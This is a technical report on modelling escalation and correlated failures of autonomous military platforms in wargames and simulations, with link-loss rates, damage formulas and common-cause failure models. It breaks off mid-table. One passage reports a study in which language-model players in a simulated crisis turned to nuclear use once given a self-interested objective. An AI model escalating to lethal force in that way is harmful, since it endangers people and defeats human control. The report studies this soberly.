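# Modelling escalation and correlated failure in AI-enabled military systems

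## What the models represent and how to choose one

A military wargame is a structured exercise in which people, or programs in their place, make decisions in a fictional conflict and face the consequences. A military simulation is a computer model that plays out a conflict from stated rules and probabilities, usually many times. Armed forces use both to train officers, try out plans and judge how new equipment might affect a crisis or a war. Autonomous platforms (aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that can carry out a task without a person at the controls) are a new reason to use them. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) recommended that analysts evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems and new operating concepts, and wargame more scenarios at the operational and strategic levels.

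Modellers of AI-enabled forces often assume that platforms fail independently and that every order arrives. These assumptions are convenient and sometimes harmless, but not when fifty drones run the same software or depend on the same satellite. All fifty can then fail in the same hour, and a model built on these assumptions will almost never produce that outcome.

### Wargames, simulations and adjudication

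Some of wargaming's best results have come from exposing planning assumptions that nobody had checked. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes a five-month game of a war between Germany and France that Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won. A working command link (the communication path by which people direct, monitor or recall a platform) is a similar assumption, because plans depend on it without anyone arguing for it.

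A wargame often uses a simulation to work out who hit what, but the players' decisions are what make it a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* also requires the players to be human, and it classifies an event in which an automated system decides as simulation-assisted analysis. Usage has since loosened. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, call their exercise a wargame although large language models chose every move. NATO's distinction is still useful because a program's choices are model output, and somebody has to check them like any other output.

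Adjudication means deciding the outcome of a player's move. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods. In free adjudication, umpires decide using their professional judgement. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result, often with dice or a computer. In semi-rigid adjudication, umpires start from the rules but can overrule them. In consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on the outcome.

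Umpires also "moderate", which means they pull an extreme result back towards the average to keep the game on course. The ministry cautions that this can easily sideline conclusions about how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. The danger is acute for correlated failure. Suppose a dice roll determines that a software fault has grounded every drone on one side. An umpire who finds this implausible, or who worries about running late, might ground only a third of them and so remove the most informative event from the game.

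### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. In 1995, NATO planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles for one air-defense target because the missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles as a major escalation. A move can therefore cross a threshold that only one side recognizes, so a model needs a separate list of thresholds for each side.

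Strategists have long pictured escalation as a ladder, with each rung a more intense level of conflict. Herman Kahn's 1965 version had 44 rungs, more than half of them involving nuclear weapons. The ladder makes a game easy to score, since an umpire can record a number each turn, but it misleads in two ways. Conflicts can widen in several directions at once (new weapons, new territory, new war aims), with no agreed ranking among them. The ladder also suggests that each step is deliberate, when a crisis can worsen without anyone choosing that. Analysts call escalation deliberate when a side means to cross a threshold, inadvertent when it means to act but does not see the threshold, and accidental when it never meant to act. If a weapon malfunctions and fires across a border, the escalation is accidental, though the victim may well believe it was deliberate.

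CISSM, a security-studies center at the University of Maryland, describes a crisis as an intermediate point between peace and war. Opponents make threats, move forces and change alert levels while diplomats keep talking, and routine preparations for war can work against the political effort to prevent it. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressed to strike first for fear of being struck. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that the fear of pre-emption can create pressure to pre-empt.

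Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines crisis stability for nuclear weapons and distinguishes it from first-strike stability, which concerns technical traits of the forces such as silo hardness and missile accuracy. Acton argues that first-strike stability is necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, because leaders also act on emotion, bad advice and misperception. Cold War analysts concentrated on the technical part at least partly because they could quantify it. Anyone modelling a drone fleet will be tempted to do the same, because link reliability and loss rates are easier to quantify than how a minister will interpret a drone that has strayed over the border. Formal measures of stability exist, but their reliability depends on how accurately they represent leaders' behaviour.

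### How platforms fail

Attrition is the loss of platforms, weapons or people during fighting, including losses to enemy fire. A model should record those losses separately from malfunctions, because a commander who knows that missiles destroyed ten drones knows the enemy attacked, while one who has only lost contact with ten drones can't be sure of the cause.

A passive failure leaves a platform doing nothing useful, as when a drone's engine stops and it falls into the sea. An active failure leaves it acting, but wrongly or against its commanders' wishes, as when a drone mistakes a friendly radar for a hostile one and attacks. A broken command link may lead to either, depending on the platform's lost-link behaviour, which is what its programmers told it to do when the link fails, such as stop, return or continue. Loss of control is the state in which commanders cannot direct or stop platforms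 that are still able to act, so it does not include a drone that has crashed into the sea.

Failures are independent when one does not change the probability of another, as when a worn bearing stops a single engine. They are correlated when they occur together more often than independence would predict. This happens in two main ways. One is a common cause, where a single fault produces several failures. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment, whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. The other is a cascade, where one failure makes others more likely. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor, and further failures followed.

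Modellers often summarise how platforms fail together with one number, the failure correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for independent failures to 1 for identical ones. This number is useful, but it leaves out a good deal, including whether the platforms stopped firing or kept firing when they failed.

### Damage before people regain control

Scharre's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares the risk of a weapon that picks its own targets with the risk of one that waits for a person's approval. He uses "loss of control" more broadly than the definition above, for any behaviour that departs from what the operator intended. Risk has two parts, the probability of such a failure and its consequence. The consequence is the damage the system can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself, which Scharre calls the damage potential. It depends on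 how hazardous the task is, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how long correction takes.

His main example compares four ways of attacking enemy radars, all of which could use the same seeker and targeting software. Suppose that software starts mistaking friendly or civilian objects for hostile radars.

- HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. If it hits the wrong thing, the operator stops firing HARMs.
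- Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it), searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It can destroy only one wrong target, but its operators may be unable to recall those already in the air.
- A hypothetical drone that asks a person to approve each target can misidentify all day without doing much harm, provided the person is paying attention.
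- The same drone without the approval step might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and could go on attacking wrong targets until its missiles ran out.

The software error is identical in all four cases, and so may be its probability. What differs is the time and the ammunition available before somebody intervenes. A modeller can put the argument into a rough formula:

D = h × min(r × T, M)

Here D is the damage from one failed platform, h the harm per wrong attack, r the rate of attack, T the time until correction and M the number of weapons aboard. Suppose a drone carries four missiles and fires one every ten minutes, and its controllers need twenty minutes to notice and stop it. It makes two wrong attacks, or four if the command link is cut. The link affects the formula through T, so a modeller who assumes the link works also unintentionally caps the modelled damage.

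A flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical copy, so Scharre says militaries should consider the total damage that all the weapons of one type in operation at once could do. Thirty of the drones above, with the same fault and no link, make 120 wrong attacks. He argues that people are idiosyncratic. One person's mistake can kill many, but thousands of people across a battlefront are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way.

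That last claim seems right about perception and judgement but weaker elsewhere. Soldiers who share a faulty map, a bad intelligence report or an unlawful order do err together, so a fair model should not treat human errors as independent if it treats machine errors as correlated. A supervisor does not bring T to zero either. At Three Mile Island, with some 2,000 alarms in the control room, the operators took eight minutes to find one wrongly closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find another stuck open. Scharre describes the accident himself and concedes that a person with a brake pedal in a fast enough car has only an illusion of control.

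He also allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. His argument is about the worst case, so it can hold even if the autonomous weapon does better on average. Testing the argument requires reporting the full distribution of outcomes, because mean losses alone would not show the events he is worried about.

Launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, since nobody can get it back. A recoverable drone can patrol during a crisis before any fighting starts, and if it selects its own targets, its commanders may have handed it the decision to open hostilities. Even a drone that never fires can cause trouble if it ignores commands. In a footnote, Scharre compares such a weapon to a mad guard dog, which everyone nearby has to work around.

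### Five kinds of model

The table sets out the main choices. The run counts are rules of thumb that vary with budget and scenario.

| Kind of model | Question it can answer | Practical runs | Where working links usually hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion-based human game | Which decisions would leaders face, and what would they argue about? | One to a handful | Turn order |
| Repeated analytic game | Does changing one condition change what people choose? | Tens, or a few hundred if sessions are short | The script |
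| Rule-based combat simulation | With plans fixed, how widely do losses vary? | Thousands or more | One success probability per platform |
| Agent-based simulation | What does a group do when each platform follows its own rules? | Hundreds to thousands | Perfect information |
| Game with language-model players | How do choices shift with goals, options or wording? | Dozens to hundreds | The turn summary |

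In a discussion-based game, a small group of experts works through a scenario, makes decisions and is told the consequences. These games cost little to set up but take up a lot of senior people's time. They can show that an outcome is plausible, but not how probable it is. Even without other limitations, too few games are run to estimate the probability of rare events. If a fleet-wide failure occurs in one conflict out of a hundred, there is a 90 percent chance that it won't appear in any of ten games, and it takes about 300 games to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once.

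Turn-based play has a hidden assumption that every order arrives. One team writes its orders, the umpire announces results, and the other team replies. Designers can add rules that restrict information or disrupt communications. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit gamed U-boat attacks on convoys and made escort commanders view the board through a screen that showed them only what they would have known at sea. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) rewrote the rules of a commercial tabletop game so that players could jam robotic combat vehicles, then ran two games between American and Russian companies. Remotely operated vehicles had distinct disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit, compared with fully autonomous or crewed vehicles, and players often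 used robotic vehicles as bait. Two games are thin evidence about real combat, but they are decent evidence that players change how they use the vehicles when communication links can break.

An analytic game is closer to an experiment. Its designers hold the scenario constant, change one factor and compare groups. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) describe a trilemma between analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement. One of their examples, the International Crisis War Game, is designed to study how cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications affect the chance of nuclear war. Expert players spend three hours playing against a scripted adversary, and a team's actions in the first round do not affect the second. The script makes teams comparable, but it also means that no team faces the consequences of its own orders going astray, even though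 the game is about attacks on communications.

Small samples are also a problem. League and Dawson report that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had not adequately quantified statistical significance. With 20 teams in each of two groups, if 30 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other chose to escalate, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four. Shorter exercises can attract more participants. A cyber escalation game by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, in which players responded to one of four briefing packets, drew more than 250.

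A rule-based combat simulation can be run thousands of times because it needs no human players. The analyst enters forces, plans and probabilities, and the computer draws random numbers. Ten thousand runs will estimate the probability of a one-in-a-hundred event to within about a fifth of a percentage point. That estimate can still be wrong however many runs there are, usually because of a single input. Suppose the analyst gives each drone a 0.9 chance of completing its mission, a figure that combines the risks of engine trouble, enemy fire and radio failure, and the program then draws each drone's outcome independently. Out of 100 drones, between 81 and 99 will succeed in nearly every run. If the 0.9 instead represented the reliability of one satellite that all the drones depend on, the average would still be 90, but in one run in ten every drone would fail.

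An agent-based simulation gives every platform its own rules (keep this distance, follow that neighbour, attack if two others agree), and the group's behaviour emerges from their interactions. It suits the study of swarms and cascades, where problems spread from one platform to the next. Each run takes longer, and there are more settings to vary. The typical programming shortcut is to let each agent read the true positions of all the others from the computer's memory, which gives it perfect information, as if its radio never failed or lagged. Making agents act on the last message they received, however old, fixes this. Reddie and colleagues write that models with built-in assumptions such as rationality or perfect information may produce "perfect, but perfectly inhuman results".

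Language-model players may offer human-like choices in large numbers, but it is unclear how far to trust those choices. League and Dawson put two nuclear-armed states into a border crisis and found that the models took peaceful ways out, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed. They ran each version only a few times and say that these runs cannot separate the effect of the game's design from the disposition of the models. A reader can check how a game treats communication links by looking at the summary that the controlling program writes for each player every turn. If the program writes the summary from the true state of the game and then carries out every order in the reply, the game gives both sides flawless communications without stating this in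 its rules.

### Combining the kinds

The UK Ministry of Defence advises using games and simulations together, since each supplies what the other lacks. For correlated failure, a sensible sequence has three steps. The first is a human game to find the decisions that matter. Players might, for example, argue longest over whether to recall every drone once a few go silent. The second is a simulation that varies the failures around that decision, including how many drones go silent, for how long, their lost-link behaviour, and whether the faults are separate or shared. Most combinations will be unremarkable, but a few will give surprising results, perhaps an outage so short that the drones are back under control before leaders have decided how to respond. The third is another human game, which presents those few cases to new players to see whether real people behave as the simulated ones did.

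Games and exercises can inform each other. Between the world wars, the US Naval War College used its game rules to improve the umpiring of exercises at sea, and used measurements from those exercises, such as the accuracy of air attacks, to update the rules. NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions that wargames are more useful early in an analysis and are generally unsuitable as its final event. This limits what the second game can do as the last step. It can show that a simulated leader behaved implausibly, but it cannot validate the simulation, and if it changes the assumptions about leaders, the simulation has to be run again.

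### The order of work

Whatever the mix, the modelling tasks come in a natural order, because most of them use the results of earlier ones.

1. Represent the command links, how people lose them, and what each platform does when that happens.
2. Identify the faults that platforms share, and work out how often they would fail together.
3. Add the ways in which one failure brings on the next.
4. Calculate attrition from combat and malfunction together, keeping the full spread of outcomes.
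5. Represent what leaders see of a malfunction, what they take it to mean and how they respond.
6. If language models are to play or umpire, find out how far their choices depend on the set-up.
7. Stress-test the whole for joint failure, including combinations that the designers thought too unlikely to bother with.
8. Only then ask whether either side, seeing what the model lets it see, would feel pressed to strike first.

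## Representing command links and their loss

A simulation in which command links never fail usually has no variable for them, so the modeller has to add one. Each platform gets a link with three possible states. A working link carries reports and orders promptly, a degraded link delivers them late or drops some, and a lost link carries nothing.

### States and rates

The modeller next sets how quickly a link moves between states. Suppose that, on average, a working link degrades once every ten hours and stays degraded for half an hour. Nine times out of ten it then recovers, and otherwise it is lost. A lost link comes back after an average of one hour.

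With these figures, the link degrades ten times for every 100 hours it works. Those ten spells add up to 5 hours of degraded service, and one of them ends in a loss that lasts an hour. Out of these 106 hours, the link works for 94.3 percent, is degraded for 4.7 percent and is lost for 0.9 percent. The program simulates this in short time steps, drawing a random number for each link at every step to decide whether it changes state. If a link leaves its state at a rate λ, its chance of leaving during a step of length t is 1 − e^(−λt). With one-minute steps, a working link has about a 0.17 percent chance of degrading at each step.

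A model needs to represent how long each outage lasts as well as the share of time lost. A link that is out 1 percent of the time might drop for 36 seconds every hour, or for one hour in every hundred. The armed drone in the earlier damage example, which carries four missiles and fires one every ten minutes, could fire at most one during the short outage but all four during the long one.

Constant rates also give a lost link the same chance of returning in the next minute whether it failed a moment ago or yesterday. This assumption suits passing interference, but not a fault that an engineer has to repair or a jammer that the enemy will run for as long as it helps. The modeller can instead draw the length of equipment outages from repair records and tie the length of jamming to the enemy's moves.

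Reports and orders travel in opposite directions and can fail separately. A commander may still get a clear picture from a drone that no longer receives orders, so control has been lost even though the screen looks normal. A platform also can't detect a lost link immediately. It usually measures the time since the last message and treats the link as lost once that time passes a limit set by its designers. A boat with a ten-second limit will drop its task at every brief fade, while one with a ten-minute limit will follow stale orders for that long before its lost-link behaviour begins.

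### Delay and shared capacity

Platforms often share a link of limited capacity, and delay rises steeply as the link fills. For a simple queue in which messages arrive at random, the average delivery time in seconds is 1/(C − A), where C is the number of messages the link can carry per second and A is the number that arrive per second. Suppose C is 10 and the platforms are boats that each send 0.4 messages per second. With 12 boats, a message takes 0.19 seconds on average. With 24 boats, it takes 2.5 seconds, thirteen times as long. A 25th boat brings arrivals up to capacity, and the queue grows without limit. A successful trial with 12 boats is therefore a poor guide to how 24 will perform.

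The US Navy ran into this in April 2025, during tests of unmanned boats and flying drones in California. According to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters story that draws on internal Navy documents, the satellite internet network Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several vehicles at once used so much data. Navy officials wrote that reliance on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". A fixed failure probability for each boat can't reproduce this, since the risk to one boat depends on how many others are operating. (Overload that passes from one relay to the next is a cascade, and needs its own treatment.)

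In the program, every report should carry the time the platform sent it, and the commander should see only the reports that have arrived. Orders also take time to travel back. With a delay of 2.5 seconds each way, an order reaches the boat five seconds after the events it responds to, and a boat doing 30 knots covers about 77 metres in that time.

### One network under many links

If each of 24 boats is cut off 1 percent of the time and their links fail independently, the chance that all 24 are cut off at a given moment is 0.01²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁸. If the boats all depend on one network and are cut off only when it fails, that chance is 1 percent.

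| At a given moment | Independent links | One shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Average number cut off | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chance that at least one is cut off | 21% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more are cut off | 0.17% | 1% |
| Chance that all 24 are cut off | 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1% |

The averages match, as they did for the drones that depended on one satellite. The shared network even looks better on most days, because the fleet is complete 99 percent of the time instead of 79 percent.

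In August 2025 a global Starlink outage left two dozen unmanned Navy boats adrift off the California coast and halted operations for almost an hour, Marine Link reports. A model in which links fail independently, with a probability anywhere near the 1 percent figure, would almost certainly never produce such an event, even if sampled every second since the universe began. A single outage cannot establish how often Starlink fails, but it shows that those boats' links did not fail independently.

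To represent the dependence, the modeller tracks the state of the network separately from that of each boat's radio, and a boat's link works only when both are working. Suppose half of each boat's 1 percent link loss comes from its own radio and half from the network. All 24 boats then lose their links together about 0.5 percent of the time, almost always because the network has failed.

A second network with the same reliability would cut the time that all boats are disconnected to 0.01 percent, provided that the two networks fail independently. That condition is hard to meet. In the April tests, Navy officials also found problems with the alternatives, radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. He may well be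 right that the service is worth buying, but a planner still needs to include the outage in the model, because the fleet has to do something during that hour.

A network can also fail for only one side. Russian troops in Ukraine used Starlink terminals brought in through third countries, at first for internet access and to relay drone video. By the end of 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), they were fitting terminals to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. They did so because Starlink works beyond the horizon and resists jamming, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. In early February 2026 SpaceX, which runs Starlink, switched off every terminal in Ukraine not on a list approved by the Ukrainian defence ministry. The Star (2026) dates the change to 1 February, and OSW (2026), a Warsaw research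 centre, to 5 February. Most Ukrainian users had registered in time and kept their service.

Accounts of the recovery time differ. OSW reports that Russian units relied mainly on traditional communications for several days, and that a Ukrainian adviser announced on 9 February that replacement terminals were reaching the front in large numbers. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 percent less effective, and that Russia will have no adequate replacement for three to five years. A model with three link states (working, degraded and lost) can fit both accounts. The Russians went from lost to degraded within days, and may take years to get from degraded to working. The percentages are rough, because the evidence comes largely from the Ukrainian side and its supporters, and other things changed at the front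 that month. Unlike the August outage, the cut-off was a choice by a company and a government, so it has no natural failure rate and belongs among the decisions in a game.

### Links in an existing simulation

Modellers rarely write a combat simulation from scratch, and some existing ones already have controls for degrading communications. According to DSIAC (2023), defense researchers and analysts use AFSIM, a framework owned by the US government, and can extend it with plug-ins. *Exploring Fog of War Concepts in Wargame Scenarios* (Tryhorn, 2021) describes one such plug-in, the Fog Analysis Tool, which lists every sensor and communication device in a scenario and lets the analyst change their settings in one window. These settings include sensor error, message delay, transfer rate and how many messages can queue.

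In the test scenario, a Blue air-defence group with radars, a commander and three missile launchers protects ten tanks from five Red bombers. Tryhorn and his colleagues ran it 100 times at each setting. With every link working, Blue lost an average of 0.25 tanks. Cutting off one launcher raised the average to 0.75, and cutting off two raised it above five. Blue lost all ten tanks when only the commander was cut off, and also when the whole network was cut. How much a link mattered thus depended on who was at the end of it. A model that gives every link the same failure probability can reproduce this only if it also records who passes information to whom.

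Blue's losses rose sharply once the message queues were short enough. When each device could hold five waiting messages, Blue lost 0.22 tanks on average, about the same as with no restriction. The average loss rose to 1.22 tanks with a limit of three messages, 4.03 with two and 8.04 with one. Tests of only mild congestion would have suggested that it has little effect.

Tryhorn published averages, and an average of about four tanks could mean four in every run or all ten in 40 percent of runs and none in the rest, which would be very different battles. The simulated cut-offs also lasted for the whole run, so no link failed and then recovered partway through. AFSIM also has a hidden assumption that tasking messages, which carry the orders, have a size of zero. In that scenario, a slow link could delay reports about the bombers but not orders to the launchers, and only a complete cut would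 stop the orders. Another result looks wrong, because the radar's range error had to reach about 125 kilometres before the defence failed, although the missiles had a blast radius of 100 metres. Tryhorn suggests that the framework may contain an error, or that the launchers' spare missiles made up for the misses. A plug-in makes it easy to degrade a link, but the modeller still has to check how the simulation uses the setting.

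### Faults that look like lost links

Three other Navy incidents in 2025 involved boats that did not do as their operators wished, for reasons other than a satellite outage.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and idled. Personnel spent the night towing them ashore and finished at 9 a.m., according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The number of boats that failed is less clear. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same report, says more than a dozen. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* recounts that Anduril, whose Lattice software controlled the boats, spoke of several boats and a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed. These accounts therefore don't support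 modelling the incident as 30 failures out of 30. To an operator, the failure would have looked much like a lost link, since the boats did nothing when sent orders, but a backup radio would not have helped.

On 23 June, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat that was pulling it. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine, but did not say whether a person or a machine had sent it. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives a fuller account, in which an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock on the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied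 to the support boat. It swerved back and forth, threw the support boat's captain into the water and then turned towards him. He had no means of taking control, and another captain put his own vessel between them. The command link had delivered the operator's message, so a model that equates a working link with control would not capture this failure.

In July, one boat stalled, and a second ran into it while officials were trying to fix the first boat's software. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes footage in which the second boat rides over the first boat's foredeck and appears to carry on. Reuters, citing a person with direct knowledge, attributed both the June and July incidents to human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The model should represent that connection separately because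 it can fail while the link to shore still works.

### What a platform does without its link

Once a link counts as lost, the platform needs a rule for what to do next. The table gives the usual effects of four such rules during an outage, assuming the platform's other systems still work.

| Behaviour | Attrition | Loss of control | What the other side sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | An idle platform is easy to hit, capture or run into | Small, if stopping also makes its weapons safe | A craft sitting still, perhaps broken, perhaps waiting |
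| Return | Fewer losses at the front, but the task goes undone and the route home may be predictable | Lasts until the platform gets home or regains contact | A withdrawal |
| Loiter | Fuel runs down while the platform stays exposed | Lasts as long as the outage, within a limited area | A patrol that won't leave or answer |
| Continue the task | Fewer idle losses, but the platform can't learn of new dangers | Lasts as long as the outage, wherever the task leads | An advance or attack that looks deliberate |

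Platforms that share a network also begin these behaviours at about the same time. To an opponent, 24 boats turning for home together look like an ordered retreat, or like an ordered attack if they all press on. The program should therefore base what the opponent sees on the whole fleet's movements as well as each boat's.

A system set to "continue" after losing its link might finish an attack that a person has chosen or search for new targets. The first is much narrower, and a model needs separate settings for the two. Just Security describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that could pursue an already selected target even if its data connection failed, although operators flew it until the final dive. Stopping also varies by platform, since a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air and a boat with its engine off will drift.

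A platform can become part of an incident without taking any action. In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had trapped an American underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Ali and Brock (2026), in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, quote a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier. The spokesperson did not say whether its communications had failed. Two days before announcing the capture, the Guards had said they attacked a US unmanned submarine trying to enter the strait, though Binnie, in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, notes that they did not connect the two events. A model may therefore need two entries for one passive failure, one for the breakdown the Pentagon described and one for the capture Iran described.

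### More autonomy as a remedy

A platform that doesn't need a command link seems the obvious answer to losing one. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the US military needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend the island because they can complete missions where communications are impossible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the same expected advantage.

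The wargame experiment by Tarraf and colleagues at the research organisation RAND offers some support, since the remotely operated vehicles were easier to exploit. Its first scenario used robotic combat vehicles under remote control, and its second, set in the 2030s, used fully autonomous ones, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are too expensive to lose* (2021). Players on both sides discussed the vehicles' limits during play and often sent them ahead as armed scouts. But the modified rules also covered AI that improved crews' awareness of the battlefield, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of removing the link. Relatively limited reconnaissance and indirect fire also allowed the Russian side to stay in place, and a more mobile enemy might have tested the autonomous vehicles harder. A tabletop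 game also can't show the effect of a shared software fault unless its rules include one.

The objection to the remedy is that it replaces passive failures with active ones. If 24 of the armed drones from the earlier example have the same targeting fault and a working link, they make 48 wrong attacks in the twenty minutes before their controllers intervene. If the link is out for an hour and they continue their task, they make 96. If they stop when the link fails, they make hardly any, but lose 24 drone-hours of work.

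If the fault appears in one such outage in a thousand, continuing causes about 0.1 wrong attacks per outage on average, while stopping loses 24 drone-hours every time. A comparison of averages will nearly always favour autonomy, but the right choice depends on how bad 96 wrong attacks in one outage would be. Commanders might accept that risk in the middle of a war to keep a defence going. In a crisis where nobody has fired yet, they have much less to gain from an uninterrupted patrol and far more to lose from a mistaken attack.

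The calculation also assumes that the outage and the fault are unrelated, which is doubtful. An enemy who jams the command link may also jam satellite navigation, and then a platform has to operate autonomously when its information is worst. Chomsky reports that Anduril has acknowledged that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine under electronic warfare that left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. Those figures reflect more than autonomous targeting, so they can't be used as a fault rate, but they are a good reason to make errors more likely in the model during jamming.

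A drone that loses its link can also follow an intermediate rule, such as flying its route but holding fire, or attacking only the targets that a person selected before the link failed. In the example, a timer that disables the weapons after twenty minutes without contact would keep the total at 48 wrong attacks, the same as with a working link. But it would also stop a drone that was working correctly from fighting, and an enemy who learned the limit could jam the link for longer than that.

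All these rules are decisions that commanders make in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares them to the instructions patients leave for when they can no longer decide for themselves, and proposes that commanders prepare similar directives for autonomous systems after extensive simulation and training. Circumstances may change after a commander signs one. If a ceasefire begins during an outage, commanders can't notify a drone that has orders to continue, and the model should allow for this.

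The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed degraded communications among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, as FAS notes. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of that directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Lost-link rules may therefore change while a model is in use, so it is safer to keep them as settings that an analyst can edit than to write them into each platform's code.

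## Representing failures with a shared cause

A satellite network is an easy shared cause to model because the boats obviously depend on it. Other shared causes are harder to spot, such as an error in a common software version, a gap in a targeting model's training data, or a bad batch of sensors.

### What the independent model hides

When platforms fail independently, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. If N platforms each fail with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them fail is

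P(K = k) = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k platforms out of N. The average number of failures is Np and the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)). For 1,000 drones that each fail 2 percent of the time, that means 20 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Nearly every mission loses between 7 and 33 drones, so a commander who needs 950 of them working has little to worry about.

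If each mission also has a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that disables 90 percent of the drones, and the background failure rate is lowered to 1.1 percent to compensate, the average loss is still 20 drones. But 99 missions in 100 lose about 11 drones, and the other loses about 900, which leaves the commander who needs 950 drones with about 100. The standard deviation rises to 89.

Testing can miss a shared fault. A series of 50 test missions has a 60 percent chance of never encountering it, and the testers would then report a failure rate of about 1.1 percent, lower than the true rate. Even a long service record won't reveal the fault if it gives only a pooled failure rate, since 2 percent fits both models, so a modeller should ask for the losses in each mission.

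### Formulas for shared faults

The usual way to bring in a shared cause is to let the failure rate itself change from mission to mission. Call the rate on a given mission θ. Every platform has the same θ that day, and the platforms then fail independently at that rate. The chance that two particular platforms both fail is p² + Var(θ), where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance. The failure correlation is

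ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

In the drone example, ρ is about 0.40. If one drone has failed, the chance that another has failed is 41 percent, compared with 2 percent if failures were independent.

This reasoning goes back to the software-reliability theorists Eckhardt and Lee, who noticed that some inputs are hard for every program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI systems that check each other's work. The chance that one system makes an error and the other misses it is the first system's error rate times the second's miss rate, plus a covariance, which is positive when the same situations are hard for both.

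The standard models differ in how θ varies. The beta-factor model, which comes from nuclear reliability engineering, splits p into a common part, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p. A common-cause failure makes everything in the group fail. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, the documentation for a commercial reliability tool, lists the model as the default and the most basic option, because it ignores every outcome between individual failures and the loss of the whole group. When p is small, β and ρ are nearly equal.

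The common-shock model allows for partial losses. A shock strikes with probability s and disables each platform with probability g, on top of a background failure rate q:

P(K = k) = (1 − s) × Bin(k; N, q) + s × Bin(k; N, g + (1 − g)q)

Bin(k; N, q) is the binomial formula above with q in place of p. The drone example is a common-shock model with s = 0.01, g = 0.9 and q = 0.011.

The beta-binomial distribution replaces the two kinds of day, good and bad, with a continuous range. It draws θ from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b:

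P(K = k) = C(N, k) × B(k + a, N − k + b) / B(a, b)

Here B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. The average rate p is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1), so a modeller can choose p and ρ and calculate a and b from them. An average rate of 2 percent and a ρ of 0.40 give a = 0.03 and b = 1.47.

The table compares the models for 1,000 drones. Average losses are about 20 drones in all four, and the last three also have the same ρ, 0.40.

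| Model | Most common result | Chance of losing 100 to 500 | Chance of losing more than 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 20 lost | Practically none | Practically none |
| Beta-factor, β = 0.4 | About 12 lost | Practically none | 0.8% (all 1,000) |
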